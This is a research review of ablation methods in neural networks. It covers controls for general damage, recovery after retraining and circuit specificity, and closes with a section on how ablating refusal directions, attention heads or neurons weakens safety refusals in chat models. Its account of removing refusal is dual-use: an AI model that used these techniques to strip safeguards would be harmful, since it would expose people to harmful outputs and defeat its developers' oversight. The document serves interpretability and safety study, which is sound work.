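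*No Free Swap* (2026) shows how much the control can matter. The researchers removed layers from Qwen3-8B and briefly trained a small set of add-on weights. The same training lowered the intact model's perplexity from 23.5 to 17.3, so part of any improvement in the damaged model did not come from making up for the missing layers. With that gain taken into account, retraining repaired 60 percent of the damage in one setting and 48 percent in another.

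The damage right after removal is a poor predictor of how well a network can recover. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a model whose perplexity rose to 24,686 after researchers pruned half of it, which means it could hardly predict text. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it performed about as well as models pruned by other methods. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), a coding model performed better after fine-tuning when it had lost 10 or 15 percent of its neurons than when it had lost 5 percent.

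Retraining can also make the choice of which parts to remove matter little. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), researchers removed a quarter of a model's layers and retrained it. Removing random layers worked nearly as well as removing those that seemed least important. When they removed half, the choice mattered. Models kept 42.2 percent of their normalised performance when the researchers chose layers by their effect on accuracy, 31.2 percent when they used a common similarity measure, and 20.5 percent when they chose at random. Good recovery from a small removal is therefore weak evidence of what the missing layers did. Removing more layers is a more demanding test because fewer remain to compensate.

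Retraining can change the kind of errors a network makes as well as their number. In *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025) modelled a disease in which people lose fine distinctions between things before broad ones. They trained a small network to list the features of objects, then deleted its hidden neurons one by one. Without retraining, the network lost both kinds of distinction together, with errors at 58 percent of a naive model's for broad distinctions and 80 percent for fine ones. With retraining after every deletion, the errors were 0 and 62.5 percent, which matches the order in which patients lose knowledge. The pattern of errors after a chronic lesion may therefore reflect relearning as much as the lost part.

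Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) provide the clearest evidence that a function can move, in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise names in text, then pruned the half of its neurons that responded most strongly to place names. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. The concept had partly moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had already responded to related meanings. They also tracked the pruned neurons during retraining, so some of the recovery may have happened in those neurons.

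They warn that a model may recover a harmful concept in the same way after it has been removed. But their control makes it less clear that the pruned neurons were specially important. In another model, DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the place-name neurons. After eight passes of retraining, the randomly pruned model slightly exceeded its original score (0.453 against 0.443), which suggests that the extra training itself helped.

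### Telling an offset from a route

A part may only supply an offset, be the default route for some information but have a backup, or be the sole route. Each case should give a different set of results, and the table lists those inferred from the mechanisms above.

| Test | Offset only | Default route with a backup | Sole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | harm | harm, unless the backup responds at once | harm |
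| Mean ablation | no harm | harm, unless the backup responds at once | harm |
| Refitting later biases and scales | full recovery | recovery if the backup only needs new thresholds | little or no recovery |
| Fine-tuning with the part held ablated | fast recovery | fast recovery | slow recovery, or none |
| Training without the part | normal learning | learning, perhaps later | learning only if other parts can form a route |

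The name movers belong in the middle column because they have a backup that responds at once. Ablating them does so little harm that they might seem to have no role in the task. The test in *Conditional Co-Ablation* reveals their role, because ablating another head should do more damage once the name movers are gone.

Restoring the part after refitting is another test, like the return to brief silencing in the mouse experiment. If the part supplied an offset and the later biases have adjusted to its absence, restoring it adds the offset a second time. The network should then perform worse with the part than without it, like the animal in the light example once its threshold had dropped. If the network has switched to a backup instead, restoring the part should do less harm, though the two routes might overshoot together because they carry the same signal.

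The last two rows of the table are the hardest to interpret. A trained network may rely on a single route that is easy to replace, as the networks with one active head suggest. If a network can't learn without a part, the other parts couldn't replace it under that training method, but if it can, the original network still may not have had a spare route.

### Does retraining only build a new route?

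A network that recovers may have learned a new way to do the task, in which case its recovery doesn't show how the original network worked. This objection is sound when the researcher retrains every weight on the task for a long time, because a network with enough data and capacity can relearn many skills from scratch. Otchy and colleagues faced the same problem, so they chose skills that their animals couldn't practise during recovery.

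A researcher can take the same precaution with a network by refitting the later biases and scales on text that contains no examples of the task, using only the neurons' usual average activations as a target. If GPT-2 small then completed the indirect object sentences correctly again, it couldn't have relearned the task from examples, so the remaining weights must have preserved the ability and the ablation had merely disturbed them. A failure to recover would be less informative, since the ablated part might have carried information or the refitting might have been too limited.

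The speed of recovery is weaker evidence. If an ablated network regains a skill after a few hundred examples, while an otherwise similar network that never had the skill needs millions, much of the necessary machinery was probably still there. That machinery need not have been a complete backup, since Lo and colleagues found that neurons with related meanings took over the lost concept. The comparison also needs an intact network with the same extra training, for the reason given in *No Free Swap*.

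Researchers can also check whether a retrained network regains its old behaviour in detail, as the finches regained their own songs. GPT-2 small, for example, gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in particular sentences. A network that relearned the task by a new route would probably make different mistakes, so the return of the same ones would suggest that the original computation had survived. This test works best if the retraining data don't contain the original network's answers, because a network trained to imitate them could learn the mistakes too.

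Even with these checks, recovery after retraining doesn't prove that the intact network didn't use the part. The mice that lost V1 could still detect a striped patch, even though intact mice relied on V1 to do so. Likewise, the evidence about whether a network normally uses a part comes from ablating it before retraining. Retraining helps explain why that ablation did harm.

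## How can a located function be told apart from general damage?

A network can fail a task after an ablation because the ablation made it worse at everything. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that zeroing heads from a general-knowledge circuit reduced a small model's mathematics scores to zero, probably for this reason. No replacement value rules out general damage, because even an optimal constant deletes information, and every task may need that information. To show that a component does something specific, researchers have to compare the effect of ablating it with the effects of ablating other components, and the effect on one task with the effects on others.

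### Random components and random directions

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. If ablating ten selected heads lowers accuracy by 20 points and ablating ten random heads lowers it by 18, there is little reason to think the selected heads are special. The random components should be of the same kind as the selected ones, since an MLP layer usually does far more than one head. They should also come from the same layers, since damage in an early layer affects everything after it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models interpret ambiguous words, zeroed heads in layer 3 that seemed to help and compared them with other heads in layer 3. Many random sets are better than one, because a single set may happen to include an important head.

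The usual control for a direction is a random direction of the same length. Matching the length works when researchers add a vector to the residual stream but makes no difference when they ablate a direction, so for ablation they need other evidence that the control had any effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports how many completions changed wording. In two runs of 50 completions each, the number with the target behaviour was 21 and 23 without ablation, 19 and 23 after ablating a random direction, and 9 and 5 after ablating a fitted direction. Ablating the random direction still changed the wording of 42 and 44 completions.

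Random directions are a weak control, because most of them probably encode little that the network uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of equal length. This difference did not show that the effect was specific to the right vector, because three structured comparison vectors of the same length had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.824, and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085.

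The most relevant control for general damage is an intervention that does the same amount of damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared its vectors with others that disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts equally. Its own vectors shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the matched ones had almost no effect on it. Vectors of equal length, and vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, also had almost no effect.

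### Double dissociation

Another control is to test tasks that the ablation should not affect. But some tasks are more easily disrupted than others, so an ablation that harms mathematics and spares rhyming may only show that mathematics is more fragile. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability more than another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. Here is an invented example, with accuracy in percent.

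| | Mathematics | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 80 | 80 |
| Component A ablated | 40 | 78 |
| Component B ablated | 78 | 45 |

If more general damage never improves either task, the two ablations must differ in the kind of damage they do, not just the amount. If both did only general damage, ablating A would have to do more of it than ablating B, because mathematics is worse without A, but also less, because rhyming is worse without B. If ablating B had instead left rhyming at 79, the results could be explained by ablating A doing more general damage.

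In the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to copy or recall, ablating attention heads abolished copying and ablating MLPs mostly abolished recall, which is a clear double dissociation. The contrast can be much weaker in ordinary language models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed parts of the weights of five models with about 1 billion parameters and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They compared attention and MLP lesions in the same model and layer, with the same share of weights zeroed. Attention lesions produced symptoms in 56.8 percent of responses and MLP lesions in 59.4 percent, but MLP lesions led to more vague and off-topic text, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word sounds.

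A double dissociation doesn't prove that the network has two separate modules. Roll and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Plaut and Shallice, who produced crossed deficits by damaging a network without separate modules. As argued above, crossed deficits can't come from lesions that differ only in how much damage they do, but a network without modules can still be damaged in more than one way.

### Five heads for mathematics

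Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, combined several of these controls. They wanted to find the heads that matter most for a skill without testing all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B separately. They zeroed a different small group of heads in each of 100 runs and measured accuracy on 100 word problems from GSM8K, a mathematics test. They then fitted the equation

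$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \text{noise}$$

Here $y$ lists the accuracy in each run, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, $\Phi$ records which heads they zeroed in each run, and $x$ contains the unknown effect of each head. The fitting method favours solutions in which most effects are zero, which works if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. They selected the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects and tested them on the full datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

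| Heads ablated | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected, set to zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five selected, set to their means | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

General ability is the average of four tests of language and knowledge. We calculated it for the random heads from their separate results.

Zero and mean ablation give nearly the same results, so the heads' constant output explains little of the damage. Ablating the random heads shows that GSM8K is more fragile than the general tests, but not by enough to explain the result. Ablating the selected heads did the same general damage as ablating the random heads, but lowered the GSM8K score by about 35 points more. The score also fell sharply on Arithmetic, a dataset not used to choose these heads, so it is unlikely that they matter only for the wording of GSM8K. Because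 the Arithmetic questions are multiple-choice, this fall also suggests that the heads do more than help the model write long solutions.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The random heads apparently didn't come from the same layers as the selected ones. Bair and colleagues also excluded "universal heads", whose ablation damages many skills at once, so the selected heads' small effect on general ability is partly a result of this filtering. Ablating one universal head in the second layer lowered mathematics by 81.3 points, code by 63.4 and general ability by 37.9, and the model began repeating itself. A search based only on mathematics would have ranked this head above the real mathematics heads.

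The choice of unrelated tasks can affect whether a head appears to serve one specific function. In two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, ablating a single head reduced scores on a test of hazardous knowledge to chance and left scores on three general tests intact. But scores also fell to near chance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with a format very similar to that of the hazardous-knowledge test. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head probably supports the question format rather than hazardous knowledge.

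### Effect against the number of parts ablated

When a study ablates only one number of heads, the result can depend on the number chosen. A dose curve plots the effect against the number of parts ablated, or against the share of a part's weights set to zero. If the parts are specific to the target task, performance on that task should fall early while performance on unrelated tasks stays level. General damage should lower performance on all tasks, though fragile tasks will fall first. A curve for randomly chosen parts shows how much damage to expect from the number alone.

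In one run of the search on Llama-3.1-8B, the dose curve looked like this:

| Heads zeroed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −28.1 | −30.7 | −33.8 | −39.6 | −48.4 |
| General ability | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

Ablating the first head caused more than half of the damage without reducing general ability, which is strong evidence of specificity. The harm added by each further ablation grew from the second head to the fifth, although Bair and colleagues describe diminishing returns. General ability also began to fall, so some of the later damage may be less specific.

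*MIB* applies the same idea to circuits. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of a network's connections to all of them, and uses the area under the resulting curve as the score. This prevents a circuit-finding method from scoring well just because its inventors chose a favourable size.

### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested specificity on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers selected the 10 percent of components with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They built some circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, and others from individual MLP neurons. They estimated importance with two methods,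 EAP-IG and RelP.

They measured consistency as the share of a single prompt's components that also belong to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $S$ is the task's circuit and $C_i$ is the set of components selected for prompt $i$. For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap is

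$$\Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks } B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 50 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 48 on average, the gap is 2 points. Because both drops are measured on the same task, the task's fragility alone can't produce the gap.

The researchers also ablated random components of the same number and kind as those in the circuit. The third column of the table shows how much more ablating the circuit reduced accuracy than ablating the random components did, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

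| Circuit | Median reuse | Excess over random, zero / mean | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% / 59% | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 11% / 14% | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% / 49% | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% / 45% | 26.8 / 30.7 |

The first row shows why random controls aren't enough. Ablating those circuits did far more damage than ablating random components, but ablating a circuit for another task did almost as much. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they covered only about 4 percent of the neurons that mattered for a typical prompt. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation and made the neuron circuits look somewhat more specific.

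Some of the overlap comes from treating a whole MLP layer as one component. With EAP-IG, the average selection for one prompt included 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP layers in Gemma 2 2B, depending on the task, and 17 to 28 of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing most of a model's MLP layers would probably ruin its performance on any task. Selecting so many also leaves too few other MLP layers for a fully matched random control, so the 56 percent in the first row may be too high.

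The researchers also separated the components that two circuits share from those found in only one. Only addition had components that were clearly specific to it. Ablating them removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. For the other tasks, ablating the components found only in one task's circuit harmed different tasks about as much as that task, or more.

### Restoring a part in a damaged run

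Restoring an ablated component's own activation always repairs the damage, so a useful restoration test has to damage more than that component. Denoising runs the network on an altered prompt and restores one component's normal activation. If the right answer returns, the component carries something that can produce that answer. We wouldn't expect this if ablating the component had only caused general damage, but restoring random components is still needed as a comparison.

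Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used a two-way version of this test. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 letters, all B or C, and asked it to choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither is correct, but the model's preference shifts with the number of Bs. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in preference between prompts with 150 Bs and prompts with 50. They searched for heads that carry this count effect and scored them in two ways:

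$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

$\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the count effect that remains after zeroing the heads. $\Gamma$ is the shift in preference when the heads' outputs are replaced with their averages from prompts with the other count. This replacement was made in both directions, and the two recovery scores were averaged.

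A model so badly damaged that it ignored the letters would get a perfect removal score, because no count effect would remain. It would probably not get a good recovery score, which requires the patch to shift the preference in the right direction by the right amount. If $\Delta$ is 2, a shift of 1.5 scores 0.75, and so does an excessive shift of 2.5.

To see how much the scores depended on the replacement values, Li and colleagues kept the selected heads fixed and tried eight combinations of ablation and patching. They ablated with zeros, means or resampled values, and patched with means, matched examples, Gaussian noise or one of two kinds of resampling.

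| Order of the letters | Heads | Removal / recovery in the main study | Lowest removal / recovery in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.68 |

The audit was a separate run, so the last two columns aren't strictly comparable. But even its lowest scores were far above those of random heads from the same layers, which never averaged more than 0.08 in the main study. The replacement value changed the size of the effect but didn't create it. Because the audit kept the heads fixed, it doesn't test whether a search with another ablation method would have found the same ones, and different methods often find different heads.

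They also tested whether such heads matter for ordinary language. The model read 16 short reports and had to answer whether more of them supported one state, such as "open", than its opposite. Its accuracy was 77.2 percent. Zeroing eight heads, chosen using only letter prompts with yes-or-no answers, lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while zeroing random heads matched by layer lowered it by 0.8 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the eight heads may help to weigh the reports or only to produce the words "yes" and "no". Testing the same heads on an unrelated yes-or-no task would help distinguish these explanations.

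### Why the best of many looks better than it is

Suppose that none of a model's 1,000 heads matters for mathematics, but ablating any of them flips a few answers by chance, so the measured change in accuracy varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ablating the worst-looking head will then appear to lower accuracy by about 6.5 points, because the largest of 1,000 chance drops is typically about 3.2 standard deviations. This head will look special compared with an average random head, because only the first was chosen for its bad result.

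Statisticians call this the winner's curse. According to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiment design, it arises because chance errors help to make an observed effect extreme enough to be selected. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected true effect of the winner:

$$\text{expected true effect} = \text{mean} + h^2\,(\text{measured effect} - \text{mean})$$

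where the mean is the average over all candidates and $h^2$ is the share of the variation between them that reflects real differences. If the average is 0, the winner measures 10 and $h^2$ is one half, its true effect is probably about 5.

The simplest remedy is to measure the selected components again on fresh prompts. Researchers can also compare results with the most extreme value from any part when the data are shuffled. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) used this test after ablating many parts one at a time to see whether any affected comprehension and production differently.

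Li and colleagues also repeated their whole search on scrambled data. For each matched pair of prompts, they swapped the labels "many Bs" and "few Bs" with probability one half, then selected heads from scratch. In 99 repetitions, no selected set of heads matched the original score of 2.69 logits, which combines removal and recovery. This gives $p = (0+1)/(99+1) = 0.01$, the lowest value possible with 99 repetitions.

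This makes it very unlikely that the search found only noise, but it is weaker evidence that these particular heads are special. The score can't exceed the count effect, and scrambling the labels removes nearly all of that effect. With 96 pairs that each differ by about 3 logits, random swaps typically leave an average difference of about 0.3 logits. Heads that carried just a third of the real effect would probably have passed too. Comparing these heads with random heads from the same layers is a better test of whether the choice of heads matters.

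Li and colleagues could also run the scrambling test only on letters in random order. The other three orders allow only one prompt per count, so their search and final test used the same prompts. Li and colleagues partly made up for this by testing the same heads on other pairs of counts, where average removal ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 and recovery from 0.69 to 0.87 across the four orders.

Testing on new prompts doesn't remove every bias introduced by how the components were chosen. A search for the components whose ablation most harms mathematics will also tend to find components whose ablation harms performance generally, and ablating these will do the same harm on new prompts. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that choosing where to intervene by the size of the effect biases any later test of specificity. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing components for their effect on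 the target task relative to other tasks, then testing them on tasks that weren't used to choose them.

### What remains unproved

If a set of heads passes all these tests, the researcher can say that the heads matter more for the target task than for the other tasks tested, and that chance and general damage are poor explanations. The tests don't establish what the heads compute, because heads that fetch the numbers in a problem and heads that add them would both be specific to arithmetic. Bair and colleagues note that earlier research found that two of the mathematics heads attend to the first and second numbers in a sum, which suggests that these two fetch the numbers.

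The selected heads may also be far from a complete mechanism. When Bair and colleagues kept these heads and ablated most of the others, the model did poorly. The recovery test of Li and colleagues leaves the rest of the network running, so it can't show that the selected heads are enough on their own. All of these tests could miss backup parts that do nothing until the main ones fail.

Other components might pass equally well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23 percent of their combined heads and MLP layers on average. Results from one task also may not hold for a similar one. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose ablation makes a model's answers resemble impaired speech, using one task about Cinderella and another about a sandwich. The sets for the two tasks shared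 more heads than expected by chance, but only 1 of the 18 sets produced the intended impairment on both.

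## What have ablations shown about where refusal is produced?

In safety training, chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help attacking a computer network. Researchers have studied refusal by ablation more than any other safety behaviour, probably because it is easy to prompt for and count. They have located it in quite different parts of the model.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) traced refusal to one direction in the residual stream. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found many such directions, and *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2024) pointed to a few attention heads. Two other studies pointed to neurons. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) compared models before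 and after safety training, and *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studied ten models that take both images and text.

| Location | Replacement value | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | projection set to zero | general benchmarks | refusals of harmful requests fell sharply in 13 models |
| Cones of up to five dimensions | projection set to zero | random vectors, harmless requests | many directions in each cone reduced refusals |
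| One attention head | an average over the prompt, or nearly zero | all 1,024 heads, one at a time | with the average, harmful answers rose from 4 to 64 percent in one model |
| About 20,000 neurons (3 to 6 percent) | the same neuron's activation in the safety-trained model | random neurons from the same layers | over 90 percent of the safety-trained model's safety score returned |
| 48 to 130 neurons | average over harmless requests | 300 other neurons | refusals fell by 9 to 33 percentage points |

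These locations could all be right, because heads and neurons might write the direction that later components read. But the studies also used different replacement values, which may explain some of the differences between their results.

### Where is zero?

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal by ablating it, which reduced refusals of harmful requests, and whether it was sufficient by adding it, which made the models refuse harmless ones.

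The ablation did little damage to the models' general abilities. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the scores of the largest model in each of five families changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to ones the models would refuse. The changes were small partly because Arditi and colleagues chose each model's direction from many candidates and preferred those that changed little besides refusal.

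*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* questions setting the projection on the refusal direction to zero, which may be far from its natural values, as in the earlier sentiment example. Suppose the projection averages 60 for harmful requests and 40 for harmless ones. Setting it to 40 makes a harmful request look like an average harmless one, and setting it to 50 removes the signal without favouring either answer. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, replacement values of 0, 40 and 50 have doses of −5, −1 and 0. The harmless average is therefore a more natural reference point than zero, but using it still inserts a signal that the request is harmless.

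The paper tested setting the projection to its harmless average in ten models. In Llama 3 8B this controlled refusal well, but control was best when the projection went somewhat past the average. If this projection alone determined refusal, the average should have been enough. The direction may be slightly wrong, or other parts of the stream may also carry the signal. Either way, zero ablation could be so effective partly because it overshoots the average.

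The recurrent model that produced nonsense under zero ablation wrote fluent text that didn't refuse when the harmless average was used instead. A count of refusals alone would score both results as successes. However, the evidence is one printed example, and the two ablations may also have differed in the number of layers, because the paper applied its own method at one layer, while the zero ablation it set out to replicate acts at every layer.

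The reference point matters even more for images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tried to make models safer by amplifying the refusal signal. They computed the refusal direction from text and found that harmless images also had large projections on it, because all images share a component that points that way. They corrected for this by subtracting the model's average activation on plain images in random colours, a step called centring. The table shows the percentage of images that three models refused to describe with and without centring.

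| Model | Harmless, centred | Harmless, not centred | Harmful, centred | Harmful, not centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 43.3 | 26.4 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.3 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Molmo2 | 7.3 | 99.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 |

Without centring, Molmo2 refused nearly everything. Like the constant vector of the head in the first section, the shared component carries no information about whether an image is harmful, but it dominates a projection measured from zero. D'Incà and colleagues amplified the projection rather than ablating it, so their results don't directly show what zero ablation would do. But zero ablation would remove the shared component along with any information about harm, and losing that component could cause some of the damage. The small change for harmless images in Gemma 3 suggests that the problem varies a good deal between models.

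### One direction or many?

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find directions that reduce refusal when ablated, cause it when added, and leave answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then looked for cones, regions in which every direction has these properties. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal.

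A cone is weak evidence for several mechanisms, because a model that refuses by a single rule can also have one. Suppose that a model refuses whenever two numbers in the stream add up to more than 4.5. Both numbers are 3 for a harmful request and 2 for a harmless one, so the totals are 6 and 4. Setting either number to zero on the harmful request lowers the total to 3, and the model stops refusing. The two numbers correspond to perpendicular directions, and zero-ablating any direction between them also stops the refusal, so the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone.

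If the experimenter uses the harmless average instead, setting one number to 2 leaves a total of 5, and the model still refuses. Only directions more than 15 degrees from both original ones now work, and no two of these are perpendicular. The model therefore seems to have two separate refusal directions when the experimenter uses zero, but not when they use the harmless average. Wollschläger and colleagues set every projection to zero, so their cones might be narrower with another reference point.

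Perpendicular directions can still interact. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a direction perpendicular to the standard one weakened the standard one in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that don't affect each other's presence in any layer. They found several that reduced refusals more than random vectors did, and ablating four or more together had a larger effect than ablating the standard direction. This is good evidence that several signals contribute to refusal. But the signals may still be inputs to one decision, just as the two numbers in the example contribute separately to one total, and ablating both lowers it further.

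A trained search can also find a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as distributed alignment search often did in the models with planted pathways. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that input text can weaken one of their directions and reduce refusals. However, they optimised the text to do this, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary requests.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether the way a model refuses depends on its reason for refusing. In three models, they computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly related but not the same, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular).

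Adding any of the directions had much the same effect, which Joad and colleagues interpret as evidence of a single control for refusal. But at the strengths they report, the models refused nearly all requests, including harmless ones. Any sufficiently strong push towards refusal would give this result, so it can't show whether the directions work through the same mechanism. The wording of the refusals did differ. For example, a direction from questions that treat the model as human led the model to stress that it wasn't human.

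Their ablations are more informative. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories eliminated 70 to 87 percent of refusals, depending on the model. Ablating directions from single categories eliminated 0 to 74 percent, so the mixture seems to capture something that the categories share. The results for the main safety direction are harder to interpret. In the paper's table, ablating it eliminated only 2 to 14 percent of refusals, but according to the text, this nearly abolished refusals in the safety categories and left refusal rates of 30 to 50 percent in others. The low figures also conflict with the large effect that Arditi and colleagues found in two of the same models.

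### Attention heads under two ablations

Zhou and colleagues test most directly whether the ablation method changes where refusal appears to be produced. They disabled each attention head in two ways. One made the head attend equally to every token up to that point, so it passed on an average of the whole prompt. The other shrank its output almost to zero.

The researchers first looked for heads in Llama-2-7b-chat that mattered across a whole set of harmful requests. Ablating between one and five heads by averaging their attention raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 68 percentage points on one test set and 63 on another. When they instead reduced the heads' output to nearly zero, the average increases were 2 and 0 points. The ten highest-ranked heads under the two methods also overlapped very little. The gap was smaller when they chose heads separately for each request. Averaging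 attention then raised the share by 46 and 50 points, and reducing output to nearly zero raised it by 22 and 30.

Zhou and colleagues infer that the important heads extract signs of harm from the prompt, which averaging would blur. They suggest that shrinking a head's output has less effect because other parts of the network are redundant. Spoofing is another possible explanation, because a head with averaged attention still passes an output to later layers, and that output may resemble the one it produces for a harmless request. If averaging a head did more damage than zeroing it, the excess would have to come from spoofing. But each method selected its own heads, so settling the matter would require taking the heads found by averaging and setting them to zero and, separately, to their means over harmful and harmless requests together.

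The search ranked heads by how much ablating them changed the model's activations on harmful requests, but general damage changes those activations too. Zhou and colleagues do have evidence against general damage. Most of the 1,024 heads had little effect on safety when ablated individually, and ablating the selected heads only slightly lowered scores on five other tasks. But when they ablated more than about three heads, the model increasingly produced nonsense.

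Replacing all the attention weights in the safety-trained model with those from before safety training left it almost as safe. Safety training therefore can't have stored refusal mainly in the attention weights. The attention heads may supply information that the model learned to extract before safety training, which other components then use to refuse.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranks attention heads by how strongly their outputs project onto the refusal direction. This ranking isn't independent evidence that the direction represents refusal. If the direction represents harm instead, the method will select heads that respond to harm.

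### Heads that suppress refusal

Ablation can also increase refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates the probability that the model will refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

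Researchers traced the drop to a small number of heads by feeding each head's output to the probe separately. Setting the outputs of 3 percent of the heads to zero reduced the share of harmful answers to below 10 percent. Without any intervention, two of the models gave harmful answers to about 32 percent of the requests in one test set.

Yin and colleagues warn that ablating many heads can make a model's text collapse. They therefore ablated at most 3 percent of heads when generating answers, and tried 10 percent only when measuring the probe's estimate. They also rescaled the outputs to keep their size stable. They add that one activation can serve several tasks and that self-repair can hide an effect.

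The warning matters here because they counted harmful answers. Nonsense isn't harmful, so a collapse would look like an improvement in safety. Zhou and colleagues aimed to show a loss of safety, so in their experiments the same collapse made the ablation look less effective. Counting coherent refusals separately and ablating random heads from the same layers would help show how much of the improvement is real.

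Zero ablation also leaves open whether the heads suppress refusal by adding a constant vector or by responding to the content of the request. Yin and colleagues point out that the closing tokens are nearly the same for every request, yet the estimate drops only for harmful ones. This is some evidence that the heads respond to content, but the estimate for a harmless request presumably starts low and has little room to fall. Mean ablation at those tokens would be a better test.

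### Neurons before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues ran a restoration test to see whether certain neurons are sufficient to make a model safer. They selected the neurons whose activations differed most between a model without safety training and a safety-trained version. They then ran both on the same text and, at each new word, copied those neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the other model. The replacement value is therefore what the same neuron would output after safety training.

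A scoring model rated the answers, giving lower numbers to safer text. On one set of requests, Llama 2 scored −2.4 before safety training, −11.8 after it, and −12.0 with the neurons copied across. On a harder set, the scores were 5.0, −11.0 and −8.0, so copying the neurons reproduced about four fifths of the effect of safety training. The model still predicted ordinary text just as well. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no clear effect.

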